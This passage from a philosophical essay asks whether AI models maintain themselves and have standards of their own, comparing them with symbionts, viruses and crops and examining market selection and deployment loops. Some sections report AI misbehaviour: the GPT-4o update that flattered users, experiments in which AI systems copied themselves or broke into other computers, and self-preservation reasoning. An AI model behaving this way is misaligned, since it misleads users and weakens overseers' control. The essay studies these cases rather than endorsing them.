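The table puts two of the things that people call "the model" alongside the five biological cases.

| | What provides its surroundings? | What controls its reproduction? | What makes its parts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital patient | The hospital | The patient, if anyone | The patient's cells |
| Maize plant | Farmers and the weather | Mostly farmers | The plant |
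| Buchnera | The aphid | The bacterium and the aphid together | Mostly the bacterium |
| Virus | The host cell | The host cell, using the virus's genes | The host cell |
| Heart | The rest of the body | The body | Mostly the heart's cells |
| Model version | The company and its suppliers | The company | The company and its suppliers |
| Product line | The company and its suppliers | The company | The company, with help from earlier versions |

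A model version seems to have a lot in common with Buchnera. A company houses its models and decides which of them get successors, much as an aphid houses its bacteria and passes them on. The dependence is also mutual. An aphid without Buchnera grows slowly and becomes sterile, and a company that sells access to models could fail without one.

The resemblance does not extend to making parts. Sørensen, Stiller and colleagues (2024) point out in *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles* that a bacterium that gets only nutrients and similar small molecules from its host should, in theory, be able to live outside the host if someone supplied the right ones. Buchnera might not quite manage this, because it seems to need some finished parts as well. Even with unlimited electricity, blank disks and text to learn from, a model version that only answers prompts would not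 make or repair any of its weights.

A model version is therefore more like a virus, except that a virus carries genes that help the host copy it, while a model's weights play no part in copying the file that contains them.

A running copy of a model comes slightly closer to maintaining itself than the model version does, because it builds up the cache that its own continuation depends on. But each pass uses the earlier results without renewing them, and no pass restores the weights or the chips.

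The product line is the most interesting case because its parts are model versions, which can help make other versions. Barandiaran and Almendros describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek had a large model generate about 800,000 chains of reasoning and then trained smaller models on them. But people designed the procedure and ran the training.

A product line of AI models eventually ends if no new versions are made, so reproduction is part of its upkeep. Depending on others to reproduce is therefore serious for a product line, though it is harmless to a single maize plant. It is also serious for maize as a crop, which would presumably disappear from the fields within a few years if people stopped sowing it. One could reasonably say that each maize plant maintains itself but that farmers help maintain the crop. Still, the plants do more for the crop than versions do for a product line, because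 once a farmer has sown a kernel, the plant makes the next kernels itself.

### Whether heteronomy comes in degrees

Buchnera, a bacterium that lives inside aphids, makes it hard to treat heteronomy as all or nothing. Biologists have usually distinguished a resident bacterium from an organelle, a working part of the host's own cell such as a mitochondrion, by whether it imports proteins that the host makes. Sørensen and colleagues show that this distinction has blurred. At least one aphid-made protein ends up inside Buchnera, and there may be more, since a survey detected only 1,940 of the roughly 34,600 proteins predicted from the aphid's genes. The nitroplast, a former bacterium that captures nitrogen for a marine alga, imports more than 350 proteins. Mitochondria also began as bacteria, and their genomes now encode at most 66 proteins.

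Nothing in this series looks like the point at which a self-maintaining organism became a part that something else maintains, so heteronomy, in the sense that matters here, seems to be a matter of degree. That does little to support the claim that today's models maintain themselves. Baldness has no sharp boundary either, but a man with no hair is still bald. Similarly, a model version makes none of its weights or hardware, so it is at the end of the scale and not in the unclear middle.

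Degrees of self-maintenance matter more for machines that might exist later. If Schwitzgebel's robot learned to make its own legs, then its own motors and finally its own processors, no single part would be the one that made it self-maintaining.

Cases like Buchnera also raise a problem for the premise that only self-maintaining systems have standards of their own. Buchnera's ancestors lost genes over many millions of years. Enactivists could argue that they lost their own standards just as gradually, or that they lost them at some threshold, but the argument about models usually treats having a standard of one's own as all or nothing.

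There may not even be a single scale. Quanta Magazine reports that Nakayama's team discovered a microbe, Sukunaarchaeum, with a genome of just 238,000 base pairs, more than half of which is devoted to copying itself. It has its own ribosomes but apparently none of the genes for processing nutrients. Carsonella, a bacterium in sap-feeding insects, has gone roughly the other way. It has kept genes for making nutrients and lost much of its ability to reproduce on its own. It would be hard to say which of the two is more dependent. (Sukunaarchaeum may also turn out to be less extreme than it looks. Nobody has seen one yet, and a large share of its genes match nothing in the databases, so there is a slim chance that some of them do process nutrients.)

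### Files that hardly decay

One could also reply to the heteronomy view that a file of weights on a good disk can sit for years without changing. If it needs hardly any maintenance, it seems wrong to say that others maintain it.

This is partly right. "Maintains itself" and "is maintained by others" don't cover every case, because some things last without any maintenance. A pebble isn't autonomous, but it would be strange to call it heteronomous, since nothing else keeps it going. A file on a disk in a drawer is much like the pebble, at least until the disk fails.

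Something can last without maintaining itself. Bich and Arnellos quote Maturana and Varela's distinction between two ways an organization can remain constant. It can be static, with the same components throughout, or it can keep certain relations constant while its components change. A file remains constant in the first way and a cell in the second. For a similar reason, Bich and Arnellos deny that a robot that only repairs damage is autopoietic.

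A maize kernel is the strongest comparison for a defender of the file. According to Hake and Ross-Ibarra, a mature kernel can be stored dry for years. During that time it hardly does more to maintain itself than a file does. In damp soil, however, the embryo inside it can begin to build a plant. A root emerges and grows downward, then a shoot grows upward, and the seedling lives on food stored in the kernel until it can make its own. The weights on a disk don't begin to build anything when someone connects the disk to a power supply.

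The objection also applies only to the file of weights. A version in service stops within moments if the power fails. It is therefore misleading for defenders of models to cite the weights' durability when the question is what keeps the service going, and equally misleading for critics to describe the weights as if they needed constant support to survive.

### Whether living things have a special status

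Even if cells make their own parts and models don't, this difference may not give cells goals or a point of view. Enactivists think it does. Villalobos and Ward, in *Living systems*, argue that the original theory of autopoiesis, from which enactivism grew, doesn't support that view.

Thompson describes a cell as self-determining and a cash machine as heteronomous, because people design the machine and control it from outside. But Maturana thought every physical system is self-determining in one sense. Pressing a button triggers a washing machine, and the machine's structure determines what happens next. If this is all self-determination involves, a language model has it too, because a prompt triggers an answer and the model's structure determines how it responds.

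Enactivists also appeal to closure. They hold that the bacterium's loop of sensing and moving gives it a perspective from which sugar is good. Villalobos and Ward reply that a loop doesn't begin anywhere or point at anything, and that the water around the bacterium is just another part of the loop. On their view, an observer has to single out that part and describe the bacterium as aiming at something in it.

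Responding to sugar and ignoring many other things doesn't show that the bacterium values sugar, either. A candle flame needs oxygen and makes no use of argon, but it doesn't value oxygen. Villalobos and Ward allow that a closed loop and a selective response might together produce a perspective, but they think enactivists need to explain how, since neither seems to produce one alone.

The point about self-determination is convincing, because Maturana's notion is much too broad to separate bacteria from models. The argument about circles is weaker, because it concerns the loop of sensing and moving rather than the loop in which a cell makes its parts, and Bich and Arnellos warn against confusing the two. Observers don't choose what is inside the loop of production, since the cell makes its enzymes but not the sugar in the water.

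Still, having an inside isn't the same as having a point of view, so enactivists need another step. They usually appeal to adaptivity, an organism's ability to detect that its conditions are getting worse and respond. A bacterium can do this when sugar runs low, but a candle flame can't. Villalobos and Ward mention adaptivity but decide not to discuss it, so they don't show that it fails. They also say that enactivists might be right about living things on other grounds.

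Their criticism doesn't affect the claim about upkeep, since Maturana and Varela also thought that cells produce themselves and cars don't. But the criticism makes it harder to infer that a model has no standards of its own from the fact that others maintain it, because anyone who infers this has to explain why maintaining oneself would create standards.

### What would decide a particular case

To find out whether a system maintains itself, one must first define the system, since a model file, a model version and a data center have different parts. One can then list the parts and processes it would lose over time if nothing restored them, and identify what restores each. Making a part from raw materials counts much more toward self-maintenance than ordering a finished one.

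Di Paolo's condition suggests an experiment for the difficult cases. In a data center where AI agents direct the repairs, someone could switch off the agents for a month while leaving the power, the deliveries and the rest of the surroundings unchanged. If human technicians took over and the service continued, the agents' contribution was replaceable, and the test would have to continue without the technicians. If faults then piled up until the service failed, the agents had been helping to sustain the system they were part of. If an ordinary chatbot were switched off for a month, its weights would stay exactly the same, because answering questions does nothing to preserve them.

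## Whether surviving in the market gives a model standards of its own

Answering questions doesn't preserve a model's weights, but it can affect whether a company keeps offering the model. Customers leave products that disappoint them, and companies tend to build on what sells. This is commercial selection, in which models are kept, copied or dropped according to use, revenue, cost and the decisions of those who control them. It looks much like natural selection, which shaped every organism that has standards of its own. So perhaps a model that survives in the market also acquires standards of its own, even though people maintain it.

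### Whether commercial selection is evolution

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin proposed a test for evolution by natural selection that many biologists and philosophers still use. Individuals in a population must vary, some variants must survive and reproduce at higher rates than others, and offspring must inherit the traits that make the difference. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out that the test doesn't specify where the variation comes from or who does the selecting. Breeding only the calmest dogs from each litter, for example, satisfies it.

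Many markets also meet the conditions for evolution by selection, because products differ, buyers prefer some of them, and new products usually descend from old ones. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a formal treatment of how AI systems evolve, likens modified models to offspring, and likens the way developers evaluate candidates and keep some of them to differences in reproductive success.

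The largest body of evidence about inheritance comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analyzes 1.86 million models there. Developers often make a new model by fine-tuning someone else's, so the models form family trees. One tree begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 147 members across five generations. Granite 3.1 has eighteen direct offspring, only two of which have offspring of their own.

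Laufer and colleagues compared the descriptions that accompany the models, which record details such as license, language and task. Relatives resembled each other more than random pairs did, but siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random copying errors wouldn't produce this pattern. If a parent is ABCDEF and each child changes one letter at random, each child differs from its parent in one place but usually differs from its sibling in two. Siblings can be closer to each other than to their parent only if their changes tend to go in the same direction.

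Licenses show such a direction. Among about 320,000 parent–child pairs, 15% had different licenses, and 84% of those changes fitted a single ordering that ran roughly from restrictive to permissive. Some of the changes may have broken the parent's terms. But developers enter a model's license themselves, and it doesn't depend on the weights. The study therefore measures how descriptions pass from model to model, and is only indirect evidence about abilities. Models almost certainly inherit something, since a fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights.

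*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) sets stricter conditions. Model lineages form a Darwinian population if they pass on their traits with modifications, and if success in use makes developers more likely to copy, keep, fine-tune or distill them. On this account, training a single model resembles the growth of an embryo and doesn't count as evolution.

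One of the paper's experiments used tiny language models trained on Lisp, a programming language that uses many brackets. Each model's heritable trait was the proportion of its training code with intact brackets. Selection favored models that predicted properly bracketed code better than scrambled code, and the average proportion rose from 0.47 to 0.89 in 25 generations. The paper describes its assumptions as less plausible for commercial markets, where users' demands can shift quickly, a model's success may depend on what its rivals offer, and engineers can change the goal partway through.

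Boudry and Friederich reach a similar view with a different argument. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. They place AI development toward the less Darwinian end because companies borrow from competitors, improve models in large leaps and have some idea in advance of what a change will do.

Commercial selection therefore meets Lewontin's conditions, if loosely. So do the small language models described in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), which copy themselves and pass on variations to their copies. The original model copied itself too well for selection to improve it much, so the researchers deliberately built a bad copier and let it evolve in a population. A commercial model does none of its own copying. Since both kinds of model can meet Lewontin's conditions, meeting them can't show that a model does anything to keep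 itself in existence.

### Winning by losing nobody

Some simple arithmetic makes the same point. Suppose a company offers three variants of a model to equal numbers of customers. In each round, 90% of variant A's customers stay, 95% of B's and all of C's. Customers who leave don't switch to another variant. If *p* is a variant's share of the remaining customers and *w* is its retention rate, its share in the next round is

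p′ = p·w / Σ(p·w)

where the sum covers all three variants. In the first round the sum is 0.95, so A's share falls from 33.3% to 0.300/0.95, or 31.6%.

| Variant | Retention per round | Share at start | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 33.3% | 31.6% | 17.9% | 0.5% |
| B | 0.95 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 30.7% | 7.1% |
| C | 1.00 | 33.3% | 35.1% | 51.4% | 92.4% |

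After ten rounds, C has just over half the market without gaining any customers. About 35% of the original customers have left the market, and none of them were C's.

The same formula would describe a beach with equal amounts of three kinds of rock, if the waves ground away 10% of one kind each century, 5% of another and none of the third. The hardest rock would eventually make up almost all of the beach, but nobody would say that it had met a standard of its own. The formula also applies whatever causes the differences in *w*. Customers might stay with variant C because it gives better answers, costs less or came preinstalled on their phones.

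### Agents that never learned the rules

A model's survival, unlike a rock's, may depend on what it does, specifically how it answers. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, using populations of twenty agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any question. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, which involved multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other.

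Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer also cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right four times out of five to break even. In the other, wrong answers carried no penalty, but the agent paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. The experimenters replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy of the prompt used by one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents had no memory, and nobody told them about the payments, the possibility of bankruptcy or how well they were doing.

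Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that penalized errors. In the market that charged for tokens, average length fell from 309 tokens to 160, accuracy fell to 10%, and prompts came to include lines such as "Silence is mandatory". The model does better at arithmetic when it writes out its working, so selection for short answers also selected for wrong ones, even though the payment rule didn't penalize accuracy.

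For comparison, Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version in which they removed two agents at random each round. Accuracy also rose, from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs this could be chance, but it may mean that rewording a prompt tends to make it more elaborate. Some of the improvement in the first market might have happened without selection. The collapse in the token market is stronger evidence of selection because it went against this tendency.

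An agent's place in these markets depended on its behavior. In the token market, an agent that wrote 309 tokens every time would lose 209 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth round. One could say that brevity was good for an agent. But only the population adapted, and an individual agent couldn't respond to its falling balance the way a bacterium responds when sugar runs low.

The experimenters could also have changed the payment rule so that long answers succeeded. That alone doesn't show that the standard was theirs, since a warmer climate can likewise turn an animal's thick fur from an advantage into a handicap. But the fur becomes a handicap because the animal overheats, whereas an agent with a negative balance would keep doing arithmetic exactly as before if the experimenters' program didn't remove it.

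### Who has decided whether models stay

Real companies also make decisions that no simple payment rule captures. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back because, it later explained, some paying users had asked for more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to other models. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users were making replacements by the time OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. These users could try to reproduce what they liked about GPT-4o, but without its weights, which OpenAI held.

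OpenAI also retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The company had shaped GPT-5.1's personality partly in response to people who missed GPT-4o's warmth, but removed it less than a month after GPT-4o. Both models stayed available to developers through the API.

Anthropic has partly separated a model's survival from its sales. On November 4, 2025, it announced a commitment to preserve model weights (Haggstrom, *On model weight preservation*). The commitment covers released models, whether or not they sold well, and models that Anthropic uses heavily inside the company. However, Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available to users after its retirement partly because the model was popular, and made no similar commitment for future models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*.

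Governments can overrule both buyers and developers. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were unavailable until July 1, regardless of how satisfied Anthropic's customers were. Lawfare described the episode that October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

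A model can also fail before it has any customers. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests.

| Decision | Date | Who decided | Role of buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
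| Withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT | August 2025 | Developer | They objected afterward |
| Restore GPT-4o | August 2025 | Developer | Their protests prompted it |
| Preserve weights of released Claude models | November 2025 | Developer | None required |
| Keep Opus 3 available after retirement | 2026 | Developer | Its popularity was a reason |
| Retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT | February 2026 | Developer | Few still chose it |
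| Withdraw two Anthropic models | June 2026 | State | None |
| Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Developer | None, since it was unreleased |

Buyers didn't make any of these decisions, though they clearly influenced some. Their influence is probably greater than the table suggests, because the news covers disputed cases but usually not products that slowly lose their customers. Even so, a few people at the developer do much of the selecting, weighing sales against cost, safety and reputation, so it is misleading to say that "the market" selects models.

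### Functions that come from past success

Some philosophers think selection creates standards, whoever does the selecting. On the *selected-effects* theory, which Ruth Millikan and others developed, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favored it. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, because it helped earlier animals survive and have offspring with hearts. A heart therefore malfunctions if it pumps badly, but not if it is merely quiet.

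The theory extends to some artifacts. Artiga's *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* gives the example of stone points for spears and arrows. People seem to have kept making the designs that killed animals, so killing animals is the points' function. By the same reasoning, if developers kept and copied a family of models because it retained subscribers, then retaining subscribers is one of that family's functions.

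New inventions are a problem for this theory. Gideon Sundback's first zipper was for fastening clothes, though nobody had yet copied a zipper. Artifacts that never work are also a problem. A nazar, an eye-shaped amulet, is supposed to protect its wearer from the evil eye, but if there is no evil eye, no nazar has ever done so. Artiga therefore adds people's intentions to the theory. An effect is a clear case of an artifact's function if people have reproduced that type of artifact partly because of the effect, and if someone who designs, makes or uses the artifact intends it to have that effect.

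Answering questions is a clear function of a chatbot on Artiga's theory. Making users emotionally attached is harder to classify. It might help a model line spread even if nobody at the company intended it, much as a totem pole can strengthen a group's identity without anyone intending it. The theory would treat this as at most a marginal function.

On a *persistence* theory, an artifact's function consists of the effects that now help its kind persist, regardless of its history. This can help people who want to change a technology predict where they will meet resistance. If a line of models stays profitable because users are attached to it, a critic who asks the company to reduce that attachment should expect more resistance than someone who reports a bug, because the attachment keeps the product going. A model's function could also change while its weights stayed the same. If museums began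 paying to keep old models running, a model's historical interest might become part of its function.

### Whether organizational functions are historical too

Defenders of the organizational account, on which a part has a function if it helps to maintain the system that maintains it, wanted to avoid relying on history. They complain that the selected-effects theory makes a trait's current activity irrelevant to its function. Artiga (2011), in *Re-Organizing Organizational Accounts of Function*, illustrates the complaint with lungs. Most people would learn what lungs are for by looking at what they do in the body, and wouldn't think they had to investigate how lungs evolved.

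Artiga and Manolo Martínez later argued that the organizational account also relies on history. Their example was donkey semen, which does nothing to maintain the donkey that produces it. Organizational theorists had explained its function by appealing to a larger system that includes parent and offspring. Artiga and Martínez replied that this system is just the lineage. Semen would then have its function because earlier semen led to more donkeys, which is what a selected-effects theorist would say.

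Mossio and Saborido (2016), in *Functions, organization and etiology*, answer that this misunderstands closure. The heart at one moment helps to maintain the lungs at the next, and the lungs then help to maintain the heart. Over time these dependencies form a line, which becomes a circle only when a theorist treats the earlier and later heart as the same part and ignores the difference in time. They think a theorist can do the same with a chain of dependence from parent to offspring. A theorist has to watch for long enough to see the pattern repeat, but the function doesn't depend on how long the pattern has existed, and a part could even have a function that it performs only once.

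This answer works well for hearts, because a heart's current pumping is part of the pattern, but it's less convincing for semen. The obvious reason to treat the semen of two donkeys as the same part is that one donkey descends from the other, and descent is a historical fact. Mossio and Saborido say that the unbroken chain of dependence matters, not reproduction as such, but it's hard to describe that chain across generations without mentioning reproduction. They do show that their account needs much less history than the selected-effects theory, because it doesn't require competition among variants.

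The money a commercial model brings in may pay for training its successor, which may then replace it. In this respect, the model can resemble semen, which helps produce a new organism, more than a heart, which helps keep its own organism alive. On either side's reading, the model could have the function of helping to produce the next version, but this would benefit the company or the product line, not the version that earned the money.

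The four theories disagree about particular cases:

| Theory | Does the first model of a new kind have a function? | Is making users attached a function? |
|---|---|---|
| Selected effects | Not yet | Yes, if earlier models spread because of it |
| Artiga's dual-aspect theory | A marginal one, from its designers' intentions | Marginally, unless someone in control intends it |
| Persistence | Yes, if its effects already help its kind to persist | Yes, if the kind now persists partly because of it |
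| Organizational | Yes, once it helps to maintain the company that maintains it | Yes, if it helps to maintain the company |

On any of these theories, though, the standard a function sets need not be the model's own. A function can even conflict with what an organism needs to survive. Boudry and Friederich mention social insects that die attacking an intruder to protect their hive. Selection favored the attack, so on the selected-effects theory the insect is working as it should, even though the attack kills it.

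### Natural selection also works from outside

Someone who thinks models have standards of their own can still compare them to organisms. No bacterium chose to need sugar or to swim toward it. Over many generations, bacteria that swam the wrong way left fewer descendants. If a bacterium's standards are its own even though its environment selected for them, it seems unfair to say that a model's standards belong to someone else because customers and developers selected for them.

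Whether a person or an environment does the selecting doesn't settle whether the standards belong to the selector or to the thing selected. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's claim in *On the Origin of Species* that "Man selects only for his own good", whereas nature selects for the good of the creature. But sheepdogs have needs of their own even though people bred them for usefulness. Natural selection doesn't reliably serve the creature's good either, since some insects die for their hive.

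A better enactivist reply is that selection doesn't give anything standards of its own in either case. Mossio and Saborido, whose theory is close to enactivism on this point, trace biological functions to how each organism is organized rather than to its ancestors' success. Selection explains why so many bacteria swim toward sugar, but a bacterium needs sugar because of its current metabolism.

A thought experiment supports this. Suppose that lightning struck a swamp and, by chance, assembled a perfect copy of a living bacterium. The copy would have no ancestors and no history of selection, but without sugar it would soon run down like any other bacterium. The rocks on the beach, by contrast, have gone through many rounds of sorting and need nothing. So a thing can have needs without a history of selection, and surviving a process like selection isn't enough to give it any. Selected-effects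 theorists may not be persuaded, because they can deny that any part of the swamp bacterium has a function. Artiga also thinks that intuitions about such creatures are much less clear than the intuition that a part's current activity matters.

A fox that kills a healthy rabbit ends the rabbit's maintenance of itself, whereas a company that retires a model ends its own maintenance of the model. This difference separates organisms from models better than whether they end through internal failure or somebody's decision, because the rabbit hadn't failed to maintain itself and, in a sense, the fox decided to kill it.

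This answers the objection only for people who accept that a thing's own standards come from self-maintenance, and there are reasons to doubt that self-maintenance is the only possible source. A selected-effects theorist can consistently say that a model has standards in the same sense as a heart. Enactivists could agree, and would add only that the heart's standards belong to the animal and the model's to the company.

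### Whether the market could favor models that maintain themselves

Selection might still matter indirectly, by producing models that maintain themselves. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems could evolve a drive for self-preservation if they copied themselves and competed without human supervision. They think today's systems are more like domesticated animals, because people control which ones reproduce. They expect developers to weed out any that seem selfish. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra over its alignment results fits that expectation.

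The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are less confident. Their paper *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that even breeding can go wrong, because developers have to judge a complex system by its behavior in tests and can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so.

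Self-copying would make AI evolution more Darwinian and could be dangerous, but it wouldn't by itself make the systems self-maintaining. Viruses evolve by natural selection, yet they rely on their hosts to build their parts.

A model might also try to stay in operation for a reason unrelated to selection. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." A robot that avoids being switched off for this reason is protecting itself in order to fetch coffee, and it would lose that reason if its owner no longer wanted any. Enactivists hold that an organism's goals, by contrast, arise from its need to keep going.

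Commercial pressure probably works against self-maintenance as long as companies supply power, repairs and backups. A model that spent computing time on its own upkeep would cost more to run and offer customers nothing extra. Something similar seems to have happened to the bacterium Buchnera, which lost many of its genes while living sheltered inside aphids. The pressure could reverse if AI agents became cheaper than technicians at repairing data centers. Companies would then have a reason to select agents for how well they kept the machines running, including the ones the agents ran on.

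## Whether a loop of use and retraining could become self-maintaining

An AI agent that repaired the machines it ran on would help maintain itself. Less direct loops already exist, called *deployment loops*, in which a model's use affects what people later train, pay for or keep. For example, users rate a model's answers, and the company trains the next version partly on the ratings. Customers pay for the model, and the company spends the money on another training run. A few agents have tried to pay for their own computing, and models now do much of the work of building other models.

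Being part of a loop doesn't make something self-maintaining, since the water cycle is a loop too. Four questions help to separate the cases:

1. Who or what produces each link in the loop?
2. Who sets the criterion for change, meaning the measure that determines which changes last?
3. What does the model lose if it stops acting?
4. If someone removes a link, does the rest of the loop restore it?

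A bacterium does well on all four questions. Its parts produce one another, its own survival sets the standard, it falls apart if its metabolism stops, and it can patch a damaged membrane. It can't replace sugar that someone has taken away, but sugar is a supply and not a link in the loop. It also can't restore every link, because a bacterium that lost all its ribosomes would have nothing to build new ones with. So on the fourth question, loops can differ in how much they can repair.

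### A habit that maintains itself

*Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior* (Egbert and Barandiaran, 2014) uses a simulated robot to show what a self-maintaining loop could look like without a metabolism. It compares a habit to a path across a field. Walking wears down the grass, and the worn path attracts more walkers.

In the robot, a collection of nodes plays the part of the grass. Each node records one state of the robot's sensors and motors, and how that state was changing at the time. When the robot comes close to the same state again, the node pushes the motors to do what they did before. How hard it pushes depends on its strength, *w*, which changes at the rate

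dw/dt = −1 + 10d

where *d* measures how close the robot's present state is to the recorded one. It is 1 for an exact match and almost 0 for anything far away. A node therefore loses one unit of strength per unit of time while the robot is elsewhere, and gains nine while the match is exact. To hold steady, it needs the equivalent of an exact match for a tenth of the time. A new node that the robot never revisits has only about 15% of its original influence left after 1,000 units of time.

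In one experiment, Egbert and Barandiaran made the robot drive toward a light for 100 units of time and then left the nodes in control. They repeatedly moved the robot to random places, and it kept driving toward the light, even after the original nodes would have faded without reinforcement. In another experiment, they gave the robot 5,000 random nodes and no training, and it settled into a few repeated patterns, such as driving around the light in a square with rounded corners.

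The nodes produce the robot's behavior, and that behavior renews the nodes. The experimenters wrote the renewal rule, but it favors whatever the robot repeats and doesn't specify that approaching a light is good. If something prevents the robot from acting out a habit, the nodes fade and the habit disappears. But the habit can recover from some disturbances, as it did when the experimenters moved the robot.

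The habit maintains itself here, but it doesn't maintain the robot, whose simulated wheels would be fine without it. Egbert and Barandiaran leave open whether autonomy takes one habit or a whole network of them. *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network*, a later study in the same tradition, gives habits a role in behavior like that of cells in biology. If that is right, a language model would need dispositions that last only because the model keeps acting on them to have something self-maintaining about it, but it wouldn't have to make its own chips.

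### The update that flattered users

ChatGPT went through something superficially similar in April 2025. On April 25, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes in the update had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The ratings therefore probably contributed to the flattery but may not have been the main cause.

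Users' approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the small number of users in an early test seemed to like it. By Sunday, April 27, the company had changed its mind. It adjusted the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company was also refining its training techniques to steer the model away from flattery.

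Repeating a behavior strengthens it directly in the robot, whereas in ChatGPT, users gave agreeable answers good ratings, which OpenAI then used in training. Those ratings must have come from conversations with earlier versions, because the flattering version didn't exist yet. OpenAI withdrew that version within days, so there can hardly have been time to train another on its ratings, and the loop went around about once.

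The flattery also didn't depend on continued use. If everyone had stopped using ChatGPT for a year, the same weights would have produced just as much flattery afterward. When OpenAI withdrew the update, nothing else in the loop brought it back.

A company could build a loop that was much more like a habit by retraining a model every night on that day's user ratings, with nobody checking the result, and letting the weights drift back toward a neutral starting point unless new ratings kept them away. The model's tendency to flatter would then last only as long as it kept flattering users and they kept rating flattery highly. The users would be part of the habit's surroundings, as the light is for the robot.

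Such a disposition would very likely count as sustaining itself in Egbert and Barandiaran's sense. One difference is that the robot's rule strengthens anything the robot repeats, while the nightly retraining would strengthen only what users approved of. That may not matter much, since a habit can also die out in surroundings that don't support it. But at most the disposition would maintain itself, not the whole model. The company would still run the retraining, and the model's weights and servers would depend on the company as much as before.

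### Whether a successor is the same model

Use can also support retraining through a longer loop, in which a model's earnings help pay for the next training run. The more a company earns, the less it needs investors to cover the cost. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), which covers the documents Anthropic filed before its planned stock market listing, reports that the company became profitable in record time. It also lists enormous infrastructure spending commitments and the volatility of large customers as risks. Profits strengthen the case that a company and its models form a self-maintaining loop. Whether the model itself gains anything depends on its relation to the successor it helps pay for.

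A model's successor could continue it, descend from it or replace it. A caterpillar continues as a butterfly, a calf descends from a cow, and a new bus replaces an old one on the same route. If successors continue a model, its revenue sustains it something like food does, but if they only replace it, that revenue pays for its removal.

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. Each involved new post-training, the stage that turns a model that only predicts text into an assistant. OpenAI says it starts post-training from a pretrained base model, fine-tunes it on ideal responses written by people or existing models, and then applies reinforcement learning. Successive updates therefore look more like siblings than like stages of a single model's life, despite the shared name. However, a later update may have learned partly from text that an earlier one wrote.

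Testing and withdrawal also count against the view that an updated model is the old one continued. When OpenAI tries an update on a few users, the old version goes on answering everyone else. If the update were the old model continued, one model would have become two, and they can't both be identical to the original. The rollback in April 2025 is just as hard to reconcile with that view, because OpenAI dropped the later version and went back to the earlier one, whereas a butterfly can't be turned back into a caterpillar.

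For a new generation, the company may change the model's design and start again from random weights, so that the successor inherits no weights from the old model. The successor may still inherit something through training text that the old model generated or code that it wrote. This is a kind of descent, but it is more like what a teacher passes to a pupil than what a parent passes to a child. The new model also replaces the old one when the company puts it in the app instead.

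A thing that maintains itself must still exist afterward, so a model that only passes its traits to a successor hasn't maintained itself. This holds even if the model calls its whole lineage "I", just as a father who calls his daughter a continuation of himself will still die. For some other purposes, strict identity doesn't seem to matter, and we can ask only how much passes from one model to the next. A person who misses GPT-4o's warmth, for example, may be perfectly happy with a different model that has it.

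The revenue loop therefore supports the product line and the company much better than it supports any single version. If a version stopped earning money, the company would probably remove it from its list of models, but the version's weights would stay the same. If the revenue itself stopped, the company, not the model, would have to look for investors or something else to sell.

### Agents that pay for their own computing

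An agent that paid its own bills would no longer need a company to collect and spend the money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) applies the term to AI systems that can "economically sustain and extend their own operation" without human involvement, and argues they are a near-term possibility. Two trials have put something similar into practice.

Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, a computing platform, launched Spore.fun in December 2024. Each AI agent on Spore.fun issued its own cryptocurrency token, promoted it on the social network X and used the proceeds to rent computing. If the agent's tokens reached a total value of $500,000, it could produce offspring with slightly different settings. If they didn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the program destroyed the agent. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes the design as creating "a self-sustaining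 system of intelligence".

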